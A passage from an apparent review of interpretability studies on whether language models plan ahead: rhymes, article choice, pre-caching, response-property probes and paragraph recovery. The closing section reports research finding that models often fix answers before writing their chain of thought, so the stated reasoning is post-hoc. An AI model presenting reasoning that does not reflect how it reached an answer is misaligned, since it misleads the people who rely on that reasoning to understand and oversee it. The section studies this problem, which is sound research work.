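Maar and colleagues report backward planning in rhymes in every model they tested, from 1B parameters upwards, but Hanna and Ameisen find little of it even at 14B. Both teams studied instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Their tests also differ in several ways.

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
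|---|---|---|
| What they steer | Selected features for rhyme sounds, on the last word of the first line | The average difference between two rhyme families, at the best layer and position |
| What the model has in front of it when it fills in the last word | Both lines, with steering still on | The second line only, with no steering |
| What counts as success | The new rhyme is more frequent after the steered line than after the original line | The intended rhyme family is more frequent than the other families |
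| Result | About equally frequent | Above chance in every model |

A small influence of the rhyme on the earlier words can show up when the first line is deleted but may make no difference to the ending when that line is present, because the model can then get the sound from it. An invented example shows how one model could produce both results. Suppose the words of a steered line add 1 to the logit of every word in the new rhyme family. If words in that family together had a 3% chance of ending the line without the first line present, the addition multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.7, and raises the chance to about 8%, an obvious effect over a thousand lines. Now suppose the first line is restored, steering is on, and the most likely word in the family has a logit 3 above that of the most likely word outside it in 40% of couplets and 3 below in the rest. Adding 1 never changes which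 of the two is more likely, so a model that always takes the most likely word reaches the new rhyme 40% of the time with or without the addition.

Real margins would vary more than those in the example, and a strong influence would change the winner in some couplets. The negative result therefore limits how much the earlier words can contribute in Qwen-3, but it can't rule out a contribution the size of the one in the example.

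Weak steering also made an effect harder to detect in Hanna and Ameisen's test. In at least 60% of cases, the steered line did not end in the new rhyme. The model probably wrote many of those lines without aiming for the new rhyme, so they would show little preparation for it, but they are still included in the average. Keeping only the lines that did end in the new rhyme would not be fair either, because they would be selected for that ending. Maar and colleagues used more effective steering vectors.

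The Qwen-3 circuit also fits the earlier concern that a model could pass the regeneration test by choosing a stock phrase late in the line. The near-end features typically respond two to four tokens before the line break, so the rhyme sound can be available in time for the model to choose "in the night". Maar and colleagues would count this choice as backward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would call it local planning.

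Most of the conflict therefore seems to come from how each team measures planning and how strictly it defines a plan. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal but add that it is weaker in small models, which they describe as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's findings. The carrot couplet in Gemma-2-2B does not contradict Maar and colleagues either, because Nainani and colleagues were looking for a plan to write a particular word, while the regeneration test detects a preference for a whole rhyme family.

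It is unclear how early in the line the rhyme begins to matter in the smaller models. One could help settle this by deleting the first line from both the original and steered versions of Hanna and Ameisen's couplets, turning the steering off, and seeing which rhyme Qwen-3 restores. If both teams are right, the steered lines should slightly favour the new rhyme, and more so at 14B than at 1.7B.

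## Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A model can choose a rhyme as late as the last word of a line, but it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" if the noun will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Only the article separates the prompt from the noun, so this is about the shortest plan that could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

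Such prompts also avoid two difficulties with couplets. First, neither "accountant" nor its first sound appears in the prompt, so the model can't just be storing a cue. Second, grammar determines whether "an" fits the noun.

### Three tests of agreement

Hanna and Ameisen wrote three sets of prompts and gave them to Qwen-3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters. For the a/an task, Claude 4 Sonnet described 108 professions and 350 everyday nouns, and the researchers checked the descriptions by hand. Each prompt begins with a solved example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because without one the models often wrote something other than "a" or "an" next.

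In the is/are task, a prompt such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. In the el/la task, which is in Spanish, "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") should continue with "el", because "pulpo" ("octopus") is masculine.

A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the a/an prompts, and one that always wrote "are" would be right on 78% of the is/are prompts. The informative figure is therefore how often a model chooses the rarer form, "an" or "is", when the sentence needs it.

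| Task | Prompts | Prompts that need the rarer form | How often models choose it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | 458 | 105 ("an") | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B, then rising with size to over 80% at 14B |
| is/are | 360 | 80 ("is") | Poor up to 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | 411 | 188 ("la") | Rising with size, but never above 60% |

The instruction-tuned models were much better than the base models at choosing "is", but slightly worse at choosing "an" from 1.7B parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because the a/an prompts resemble ordinary training text, whereas the is/are prompts need arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

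The a/an task is somewhat ambiguous, because a model that writes "a" after the description of an accountant may be planning to write "bookkeeper". The is/are task doesn't have this problem, since the subtraction has only one answer.

### The right number after the wrong verb

The smaller models might fail because they can't do the subtraction. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb and let the models continue. After the correct verb, every model gave the right number. After the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number almost every time, even when this produced "there are 1 dog".

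The 14B and 32B models did much worse after a wrong verb. After a mistaken "is", they tended to write 1 whatever the sum, so they seem to have changed the number to agree with the verb. On the a/an task, models above 4B wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time after the correct article, but even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong one.

These experiments show what a model can work out once the verb or article is in place, but not whether it had the answer in time to choose the right form. A 1.7B model might do the subtraction only when it reaches the place for the number, and so have no plan to use at "there".

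On prompts that need "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models have very few active features for the coming noun at the end of the prompt. The 4B and 8B models have many when they correctly choose "an" but noticeably fewer when they wrongly choose "a". The 14B model has many in both cases. The mid-sized models therefore seem to fail at least partly because they represent the noun too weakly before the article. The 14B model's remaining errors may come from difficulty using the noun to choose the article.

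### From "financial records" to "an"

The 14B model's attribution graph for the accountant prompt shows how the noun can influence the article. At the final "is", the description has activated features for accounting and accountants. These activate features that promote "accountant" or its beginning, "acc", which then activate a group labelled "say a/an" that raises the logit of "an". The features for the noun are the same ones that respond to the word in ordinary text, so they do not seem to be special planning features.

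To test the graphs on many prompts, the researchers selected such features automatically. They chose a feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the expected word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They then measured what share of the prompt's influence on the output passed through these features. When the correct article was "an", this share was larger on prompts where the model chose it. The share was never large, probably because much of the graph concerns the need for an article without favouring "a" or "an".

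In their main test, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features directly. When they set these features to zero on prompts that a model had got right, the probability of the correct article fell, but almost only when that article was "an". Multiplying the features by five on prompts that a model had got wrong sharply raised the probability of "an" where it was the correct article. The gains were slightly larger in larger models, but the 4B and 8B models improved too. Multiplying random features did not produce this improvement.

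The zeroing result is better evidence of what a model normally does, because zeroing adds no artificially strong signal. The multiplication result shows that the 4B and 8B models already have a working connection from the noun to the article, even though they often fail to use it. On the is/are task, both interventions again affected almost only "is", the rarer form.

### Why the plan matters mostly for the rarer form

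"A" is much more common than "an" in English, so a model with no information about the coming noun is most likely to be right if it writes "a". A plan for "accountant" therefore has to change the model's default from "a" to "an", while a plan for "biologist" requires no change.

As an invented example, suppose a model's general preference gives "a" a logit 2 higher than "an", and the features for a noun starting with a vowel add 4 to the logit of "an". Before "accountant", "an" is ahead by 2 and has a probability of 88%. Zeroing the noun's features removes the 4 and reduces the probability to 12%. If the features for "biologist" add nothing to either article, "a" has a probability of 88% before "biologist" with or without them. Now suppose a weaker model's features for "accountant" add only 1. "An" is behind by 1 and has a probability of 27%, but multiplying the features by five puts it ahead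 by 3 and raises the probability to 95%.

The small effect on "a" therefore does not show that models plan only for words that start with a vowel. A model could represent "biologist" as clearly as "accountant", but the test could hardly detect it, because the model would choose "a" anyway.

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, which reports experiments on an older model, describes the same bias towards "a". The researchers struggled to find a prompt that made GPT-2 favour "an", and gave up on the smallest version. In GPT-2 Large, they got a probability of 64% for "an" with a sentence about picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". Even this model generally predicted "an" too rarely. They suggest that smaller models may default to "a" as the best guess.

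The Spanish results need another explanation, because "el" and "la" are almost equally common among the prompts. Hanna and Ameisen found far fewer planning features there than in the a/an task, and changing them had little effect. Some were for the English word. A feature for "octopus" identifies the animal but doesn't indicate the gender of "pulpo", so the model would still have to find the Spanish noun before it could choose the article. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models in general plan for grammatical gender.

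### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the choice of article in the same 23 open models they had used for rhymes. They took ten pairs of nouns in which one starts with a vowel and the other with a consonant, such as "elephant" and "whale". They steered each pair in both directions, for 20 ordered pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote questions that suggest each noun without naming it, and the team kept those that at least two of three small models answered correctly. For each noun, they used 13 questions to build the steering vector and five for testing. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

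The researchers added the vector at a single position, which could be the last word of the question, the question mark or the line break after it. As in the rhyme experiments, they report only the best combination of layer and position. The last word usually worked best.

Steering towards "whale" on questions about elephants made "whale" more common, though it remained much rarer than on questions about whales. Steering worked better on neutral questions, where the prompt does not favour one answer so strongly. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant also made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent, and steering towards one that starts with a vowel did the opposite.

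The shift in articles is better evidence of backward planning than of where the plan forms. The vector may have worked by changing what the question seemed to be about, much as steering the last word of a first line may only change the rhyme cue. The model could then have worked out "whale" after "Answer:", without having planned it at the question mark. Even so, it would have needed some information about the noun to choose the article before it.

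The vector may instead have favoured one article directly, because the two nouns in every pair take different articles. A model that has written "a" is less likely to continue with "elephant", so the article could have changed the noun.

Maar and colleagues checked for the equivalent problem in a smaller test with verbs. They asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began its answer with "Now there". The answer was 1 for half of the 80 questions and 3 for the other half, and the team set aside ten of each for testing. They steered the model at the question mark, several tokens before the verb, but the prompt supplied all the tokens in between.

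| Correct answer | Direction of steering | Verb changed as intended | Number changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Towards "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | Towards "are 3" | 52.8% | 0% |

On the question about the keys, steering led the model to write "is" 93% of the time and the number "1" 58% of the time. If this question was one of the ten test questions with the answer 3, that 93% accounts for nearly all of the 9.4% in the table.

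To see whether the verb alone could have changed the number, the researchers left the model unsteered and added "is" to the prompt. It never wrote 1. When steering did produce 1, the vector must therefore have carried something about the number as well as the verb. (The same check would have been less informative for Qwen-3 14B, which tends to write 1 after a mistaken "is".)

In the other direction, steering often changed the verb to "are" but never changed the number to 3. In these cases, the vector may have encoded only the difference between singular and plural. Maar and colleagues therefore claim only that the model plans the number in some cases. The test used few questions and one model, so it does not support a much stronger claim.

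### A direct push towards "an"

One objection to these results is that the feature for "accountant" might directly raise the logit of "an". The two words often occur together, so the feature's direction could partly align with the direction for "an" in the matrix that produces the logits. If another part of the model promoted both articles whenever a noun was about to come, this small increase would be enough to choose between them. The noun would still have caused the article in a loose sense, but only through a fixed association between the two words.

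Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while holding all other features at their original values. The planning features could still affect the logits directly, but could no longer work through the "say a/an" features. If the objection were right, the effects should have been about as large as before. They were much weaker, and multiplying the planning features by five now hurt as often as it helped.

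In another experiment, the researchers amplified the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but much less often put "a" or "an" before it. A feature that promoted the article directly should have promoted it here too. Together, these results make it unlikely that the features affect English articles only by promoting them directly.

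A small test in Chinese had more mixed results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the choice depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten prompts that call for different measure words, then weakened the features for one prompt's noun and added those for another's. The measure word changed to suit the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52.2% in the best result for a larger one. The direct effect alone was about half as large. Hanna and Ameisen think some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the nouns' features promote them directly.

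### "An accountant" as a single unit

A model might also have learned "an accountant" as a single unit of several tokens. It would then write "an" as the start of that unit, without choosing the article to suit a separate noun.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", which are much less likely to be stored whole. This weakens the objection, although "there is 1" is a common sequence. A stronger test would use a noun that the model has never seen after any article.

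In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) ran such a test on three models of 1B to 3B parameters. They first searched the models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) for a direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted the direction to words whose spelling matches their sound and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 129 of 132 correctly, so it must reflect more than the first letter.

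They then invented 500 tokens for each model. Each began as a random vector resembling those of real words. The researchers removed its component along the sound direction d and added back a chosen amount:

z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the vector without its sound component, and α sets how strongly the token resembles a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked for an English translation, and supplied its first words, "I saw". The models wrote "a" before almost all of the invented tokens when α was set to the average for words that start with a consonant, and "an" before most of them when it was set to the average for words that start with a vowel.

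A model cannot have stored a phrase containing a token that did not exist during training, so the result answers the objection well, at least as an account of how these models choose articles in general. It is not in itself evidence of a plan, because the invented token is already in the Chinese sentence and the model only has to look it up. The model has to work out "accountant" from a description.

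To study nouns that are not yet in the text, Kim and Lee trained a linear map on Wikipedia passages. The map predicts the word after an article from the activation at which the model chooses that article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, well above the rate for other positions in the text. Kim and Lee used only passages in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the next word, which favours a high score. Because of this selection, their result does not really conflict with the poor results of the smallest Qwen-3 models, which were tested on every prompt that needed "an".

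Kim and Lee next used the map in reverse to find which direction in the earlier activation corresponds to the sound of the word after the article. Changing the activation along this direction reversed the choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers, and in 86% in Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that the models forecast the word after the article and use its sound to choose the article.

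This last result has a simpler explanation. In Kim and Lee's passages, the article always reveals whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, so the map could have learned to predict the sound from the article that the model was about to write. The direction they found would then represent the choice of article, and changing it would reverse that choice whether or not the model had a noun in mind. This explanation fits the fact that the effect appears only in the last layers, where the choice may already be settled. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation. Zeroing noun features in Qwen-3 provides better evidence that the model chooses the noun before the article.

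### From one word to a whole line

In the accountant example, the features for the noun are active at "is", the position where the model predicts "an". The model does not have to keep the plan, because after writing "an" it can work out "accountant" again from the description. But a plan for a rhyme has to influence much later words, either by remaining available at an earlier position or by forming again at each step.

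Training also gives models more reason to learn to plan for articles than for rhymes. Articles are common in ordinary text, so choosing them well improves many predictions, while preparing a rhyme helps in few texts. Hanna and Ameisen think that models therefore learn to plan for one kind of task at a time. The 14B model they studied chooses "an" reliably but shows little backward planning in couplets.

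In both tasks, a representation of the goal activates features that affect the words before it, but the components differ. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question. Head 13 in layer 39 seems particularly important for that task. A model that can plan for the next noun may therefore need to learn separate components before it can plan for the end of a line or the topic of a paragraph.

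## Predicting the content of a coming sentence or paragraph

A plan for a sentence or paragraph could be much vaguer than a plan to write "accountant" or to rhyme with "night". It might specify only that a story will soon introduce a fox, or that an essay will move on from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Such plans are hard to test because no rhyme or rule of grammar ties the later content to the words before it. Most research on them measures how much of the coming text researchers can recover from activations. Much less of it changes those activations to see whether the text changes.

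### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the next four tokens from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The model uses the activation at "in" to predict "New", but that activation might also contain information about "York".

The researchers trained linear probes to predict the later tokens. They also transplanted the activation into a run of the same model on an unrelated text, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the model then writes "New York", the information must have come from the activation. With fixed texts, transplanting at layer 14 got the second token right only about 20% of the time. It did much better when the researchers replaced the text with a learned prompt, a series of ten vectors trained to bring out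 the information in the activation.

With the learned prompt, the model got the second token right more than 48% of the time at the best layers. The linear probes were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, and a table of common two-token sequences was right 20.1% of the time. Accuracy was higher when GPT-J was more confident about what came next: 95% when its confidence was above 90%, compared with 26% when its confidence was below 30%.

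The 48% does not mean that the activation contained the second token in half of all cases. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. In the transplant experiments they also supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" as input when it predicted "York". The layers above the transplant still ran, so they could have computed "York" from an activation that represented only the arena. The lower accuracy of the linear probes fits this explanation.

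### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if an activation contains information about a later token, the model may not have computed that information to help predict the later token. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine test whether such information comes from pre-caching (work done to help with later tokens) or from breadcrumbs (work done for the next token that also happens to help with later ones). A feature for a New York arena would be a breadcrumb if the next two tokens were "New" and "York". It helps predict both, so a model that computed only what helps predict the next token would still compute it.

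Ordinary training can produce both. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at position j, and θ_i the model's weights as it uses them at position i. Because later positions attend to earlier ones, training adjusts the computation at position i according to

∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + ∂ℓ_(i+1)/∂θ_i + … + ∂ℓ_n/∂θ_i

The first term improves the prediction at position i, while the others reward the computation there for helping with later predictions. Wu and colleagues remove all the other terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions and use the information there, but training never rewards it for storing information that would help later predictions. The myopia gap, the amount by which this model's error exceeds a normal model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

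They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. In an artificial task, each position n has a random number x_n and a switch z_n that is either 0 or 1, and the model has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

The model only has to copy x_n when the switch is 0, but when it is 1 the model needs ten sines, which are hard for a two-layer model to compute all at once. It is easier to compute one sine at each position and store it, even though the current answer doesn't depend on that sine. The normally trained models did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines (0.99¹⁰) were never needed. Their error, scaled by how often the switch was on, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26.

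On ordinary text, myopic training made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch in three ways.

| Training | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Information from earlier positions reduces the normal model's error by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of this reduction, or 94%, without any training to prepare for later tokens. In another run, the researchers trained a model only on the next token but gave it the normal model's activations for all earlier positions. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to reduce the normal model's accuracy on the next token very little.

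Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. They started these runs from models already trained normally, so some pre-cached features may have survived the myopic training, in which case the true gap would be larger. All the training texts were only 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 words, so the experiments provide little evidence about preparation for a later paragraph.

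Later work on Gemma 2 also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) scores features by how far they seem to be pre-cached, then examines which ones a linear map relies on to predict up to five tokens ahead. The map relied less on the pre-cached features than on those that directly help predict the next token. The paper treats this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from overlap in the information needed to predict successive tokens. But the linear map is a probe, so it may rely on features that Gemma does not use to write those tokens.

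How far ahead a model computes also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses everything a small model computes before its first output into a short code, then measures how much information the code carries about each later token. In artificial languages with a fixed grammar, the code was informative mainly about the first few tokens. When the model had to write out a path through a network, the code was informative about tokens much further ahead. This makes sense because choosing the first step of a path well requires some information about the rest of the route, but a model can often start a grammatical sentence without determining how it will end.

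A breadcrumb can also be a plan, at least under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. In the accountant example, the features for the noun help the model predict the next token, "an", so even a myopic model could learn to use them, and the noun would still have caused the article. Pre-caching is a more natural explanation for a rhyme stored at a line break, where it may help little in predicting the first word of the next line. The topic of a paragraph is more like the noun, since it becomes useful almost as soon as the model begins a paragraph on, for example, monster trucks.

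### Six properties of a response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the whole response.

| Property | Kind of response | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answers to general questions | No correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solutions to maths problems | No correlation |
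| Which of four animals appears | A sentence that continues a story | 25% |
| Which of five options the model chooses | A short explanation, then an answer | 20% |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | An analysis of a hard question, then an answer | 50% |
| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | A short discussion, then a verdict | 50% |

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the researchers reported results for the best combination of model layer and probe size on each task. They tested four models of 7B or 8B parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the instruction-tuned models, and more weakly for the base models. On the other four properties, the probes did better than guessing for both kinds of model. They also beat guessing when trained on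 one set of prompts and tested on another, such as a different collection of stories, though accuracy fell. In a test on models of up to 72B parameters, the probes predicted response length and the animal better for larger models within a series.

Dong and colleagues define response planning as the ability of a probe to make such predictions. By this definition, a model can have a plan for something it never had to decide. For example, whether its answer will be correct depends largely on how hard the question is, so a probe can predict correctness well by detecting hard questions, but we would not normally say that the model planned its mistakes. Length and the number of steps also depend partly on the question. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a maths problem with many quantities usually takes more steps.

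Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline. A more informative baseline would be a second probe trained to predict the first model's responses from the activations of a different model that has read the same prompt. If this probe did almost as well as the first, the information would come mostly from the prompt. The comparison would be most useful for stories in which the two models choose different animals, because the prompt alone could not explain both choices.

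Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and those of most instruction-tuned models were only slightly better. The researchers conclude that the models encode more about their plans than they can report. But the activations may instead represent the type of question, and the probe may have learned how long answers to each type tend to be, in which case the model would have no planned length to report.

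They also applied the probes for animals and for answer correctness at points throughout the response. Accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle, and high again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on individual words, and finally returns to the plan as the text takes shape. However, according to the appendix, they also trained the probes on responses cut off several tokens before the key word. If most of the training examples came from the start of the response or from shortly before the key word, the probes would do worst in the middle even if the model's plan never weakened.

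The same examples make it less clear what the main scores measure. According to the appendix, they were added to the full dataset before it was split for training and testing, so some of the reported accuracy may come from activations well into the response. This probably doesn't matter much for the animals, since Hanna and Ameisen used only the last token of the prompt and got similar scores for Llama-3 8B.

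Dong and colleagues leave open whether any of this information influences the response, and name this as a main question for further research.

### From a paragraph break to a paragraph

Probes like these are limited to answers the researchers listed in advance. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) instead tried to recover the text of a whole paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break before it. Pochinkov had tried a more limited version in 2024, in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*. According to Dong and colleagues, that work found that tokens where the context shifts may encode information about the next paragraph.

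For the main experiments, the team had Llama 3.2 3B write answers of several paragraphs and recovered text from the breaks in two ways:

- The continuation method gives the same model an otherwise blank prompt that ends in a paragraph break. It replaces the activations at that break, in every layer, with those saved from the original answer, and has the model write up to 128 tokens.
- The autoencoder method relies on SONAR, a separate system that turns a text into 1,024 numbers and can turn the numbers back into text. The researchers trained a linear map to predict SONAR's numbers for the coming paragraph from the activations at the break. SONAR then turned the prediction into text.

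The researchers scored each recovered text by its cosine similarity to the real paragraph. An embedding model turns both texts into vectors, and the similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. They also used a language model to judge how well the subject and the details matched. For comparison, they had Llama write from a blank prompt, from the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and from the full original context.

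| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or better | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Activations, continuation method | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activations, autoencoder method | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full original context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the paragraph break contains about as much information as five tokens of the coming paragraph. The autoencoder method usually recovered the paragraph's subject but rarely its facts. The continuation method often missed the subject altogether but was sometimes quite accurate.

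Much of this information could be about the text as a whole. Every paragraph of an answer about volcanoes is probably about volcanoes, so an activation that represented only the answer's subject would score far above a blank prompt, which could lead to a text about anything. The autoencoder method would benefit most, because its linear map can also learn what paragraphs on a given subject tend to contain. Its scores of 76% on subject and 3% on detail suggest knowledge of the subject more than a plan for a particular paragraph. Scoring a different paragraph from the same answer, such as the one just before the break, would provide a useful baseline.

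Pochinkov and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to recover a whole answer. They summarised each answer as an outline and trained a linear map to predict the outline from the activations at the end of the prompt. The predicted outlines matched the subject at least moderately well in 54% of cases, but the prompt had already stated the subject. Only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outlines. The team thinks it more likely that the 3B model has no plan on this scale than that the linear map failed to find one.

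Two smaller experiments address the shared-subject problem by making the model change topic between paragraphs. In one, the prompt asks for 50 words on cleaning a house and then 50 words on either monster trucks or polycystic kidney disease. The researchers built hybrid activations for the paragraph break, taking the lower layers from one version of the prompt and the upper layers from the other, and used the continuation method to see which topic the model wrote about. The source of layers 25 to 35, out of 42, had the most influence on the topic. Changing the last layer also had an effect, but the team attributes this to its direct influence on the first word.

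In the other, Gemma 2 9B wrote 20 pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, and the team applied the continuation method to each token near the break. The average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The activations at the break therefore hold information about more than the subject of the text so far.

The activations at the paragraph break may not hold a plan that the model made in advance. The researchers had chosen the topics, so the break may be where the model looks up the next topic in its instructions. This would fit the breadcrumbs explanation, because the model needs that topic immediately to begin the new paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues take the low similarity before the break as moderate evidence that Gemma 2 9B concentrates on the current paragraph and forms few plans beyond it. But the method has the model continue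 writing from the transplanted activation, and the natural continuation from the middle of a paragraph is the rest of that paragraph. The method would probably miss any plan for the next paragraph that the activation also contained.

One advantage of the continuation method over a probe is that the model itself has to use the transplanted activation. The method shows that information at the break is sometimes enough to steer a paragraph towards the right content when the model has no other information to use. In normal writing, though, the model can also attend to the prompt and to everything it has written so far.

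### Exchanging the last token of two prompts

In the animal experiment described earlier, Hanna and Ameisen replaced activations with those from another prompt and left the rest of the original prompt in place. Their probes could predict the animal fairly well in some models, but patching the activations at the prompt's last token produced the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

This test somewhat favored the other prompt, because replacing the activations in every layer forced the new sentence to begin with the token that the other prompt would have produced. Even so, the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. Some of the matches with the other prompt may also have happened by chance. If a model changed its animal 27% of the time and picked one of the other three at random, it would match the other prompt in 9% of cases even if no plan had been transferred.

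One explanation for both the probe scores and the failed patches is that the model infers the animal from the story only when it reaches the place for it. For example, if the first sentence describes a walk in the woods, the activation at the last token represents the woods, and the probe predicts a fox because it has learned that woods usually lead to one. When the model reaches the place for the animal, it attends to the first sentence and also predicts a fox. The probe is therefore correct even though the model did not choose the animal in advance. Patching the activation at the last token does not change the animal because the model can still use the mention of the woods in the first sentence.

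However, the experiment can't rule out a real plan at the last token. The model might normally use that plan but rely on the first sentence when the two conflict, as in the earlier example of a model that reads both the line break and the rhyme word. The model could also store the plan at other tokens. In Dong and colleagues' version of the prompt, the story's first sentence comes before a request to continue with "one sentence that introduces a new animal character". A model could select an animal at any token of that request and attend to that token later.

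The generic descriptions of the animals are good evidence against backward planning, but less so against forward planning. A model could select "fox" at the start and still write "a small, curious" before that word, because the task doesn't require a more specific description. Larger models might also behave differently, but the largest model in this part of the experiment had 14B parameters because the software did not support patching in Qwen-3 32B.

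A stronger test would replace the activations at every token of the request at once. The request is worded the same for every story, so the tokens would line up exactly. The researchers could also block attention from the new sentence to the story's first sentence, so that the model could not work out the animal again from there. If the model still did not write the other story's animal, a plan made before writing would be much less plausible. If it did, the researchers would still have to check that the patch had carried the choice of animal and not just the other story's setting. For example, they could swap activations between two stories that were set in the same woods but had led to different animals.

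## Answers settled before the chain of thought

Before a model wrote its chain of thought, the explanation that precedes its answer, Dong and colleagues could predict better than chance which of five options it would choose. If the model has already settled on an option by then, the explanation may play no part in producing the answer, even though readers will take it as an account of how the model reached it.

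Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations just before the reasoning starts, then tried to change it. (They later renamed the paper *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.) They call an answer pre-committed if the model determines it before the chain of thought, and they call the reasoning that follows post-hoc. They studied five instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, on four kinds of yes/no question:

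- Anachronisms asks whether a sentence about a historical event contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima.
- Social Chemistry asks whether an action, such as keeping things clean, is appropriate.
- Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible.
- Logical Deduction gives clues about the order of three things and asks whether a statement about them is plausible.

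Each prompt contains four solved examples with reasoning and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The colon is the last token the model reads before it starts to write. The model must end its response with "(A)" or "(B)", and the researchers randomized which letter meant yes.

### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

If an answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, it should stay the same when the reasoning is removed. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. They replaced its response with an ellipsis and "So, the best answer is:", which made the model answer immediately.

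In a second test, GPT-5 edited the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. GPT-5 was told to change as little as possible, for instance by negating a statement or swapping a word, and to leave out any closing comment on the answer. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five models.

| Task | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
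|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were on the sports questions, where it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Cox and colleagues conclude that many of these answers are determined before the models write any reasoning. The test shows only that a model can reach the same answer without the reasoning. The model may still use the reasoning when it is present, just as a model that can get a rhyme from either of two positions may use both.

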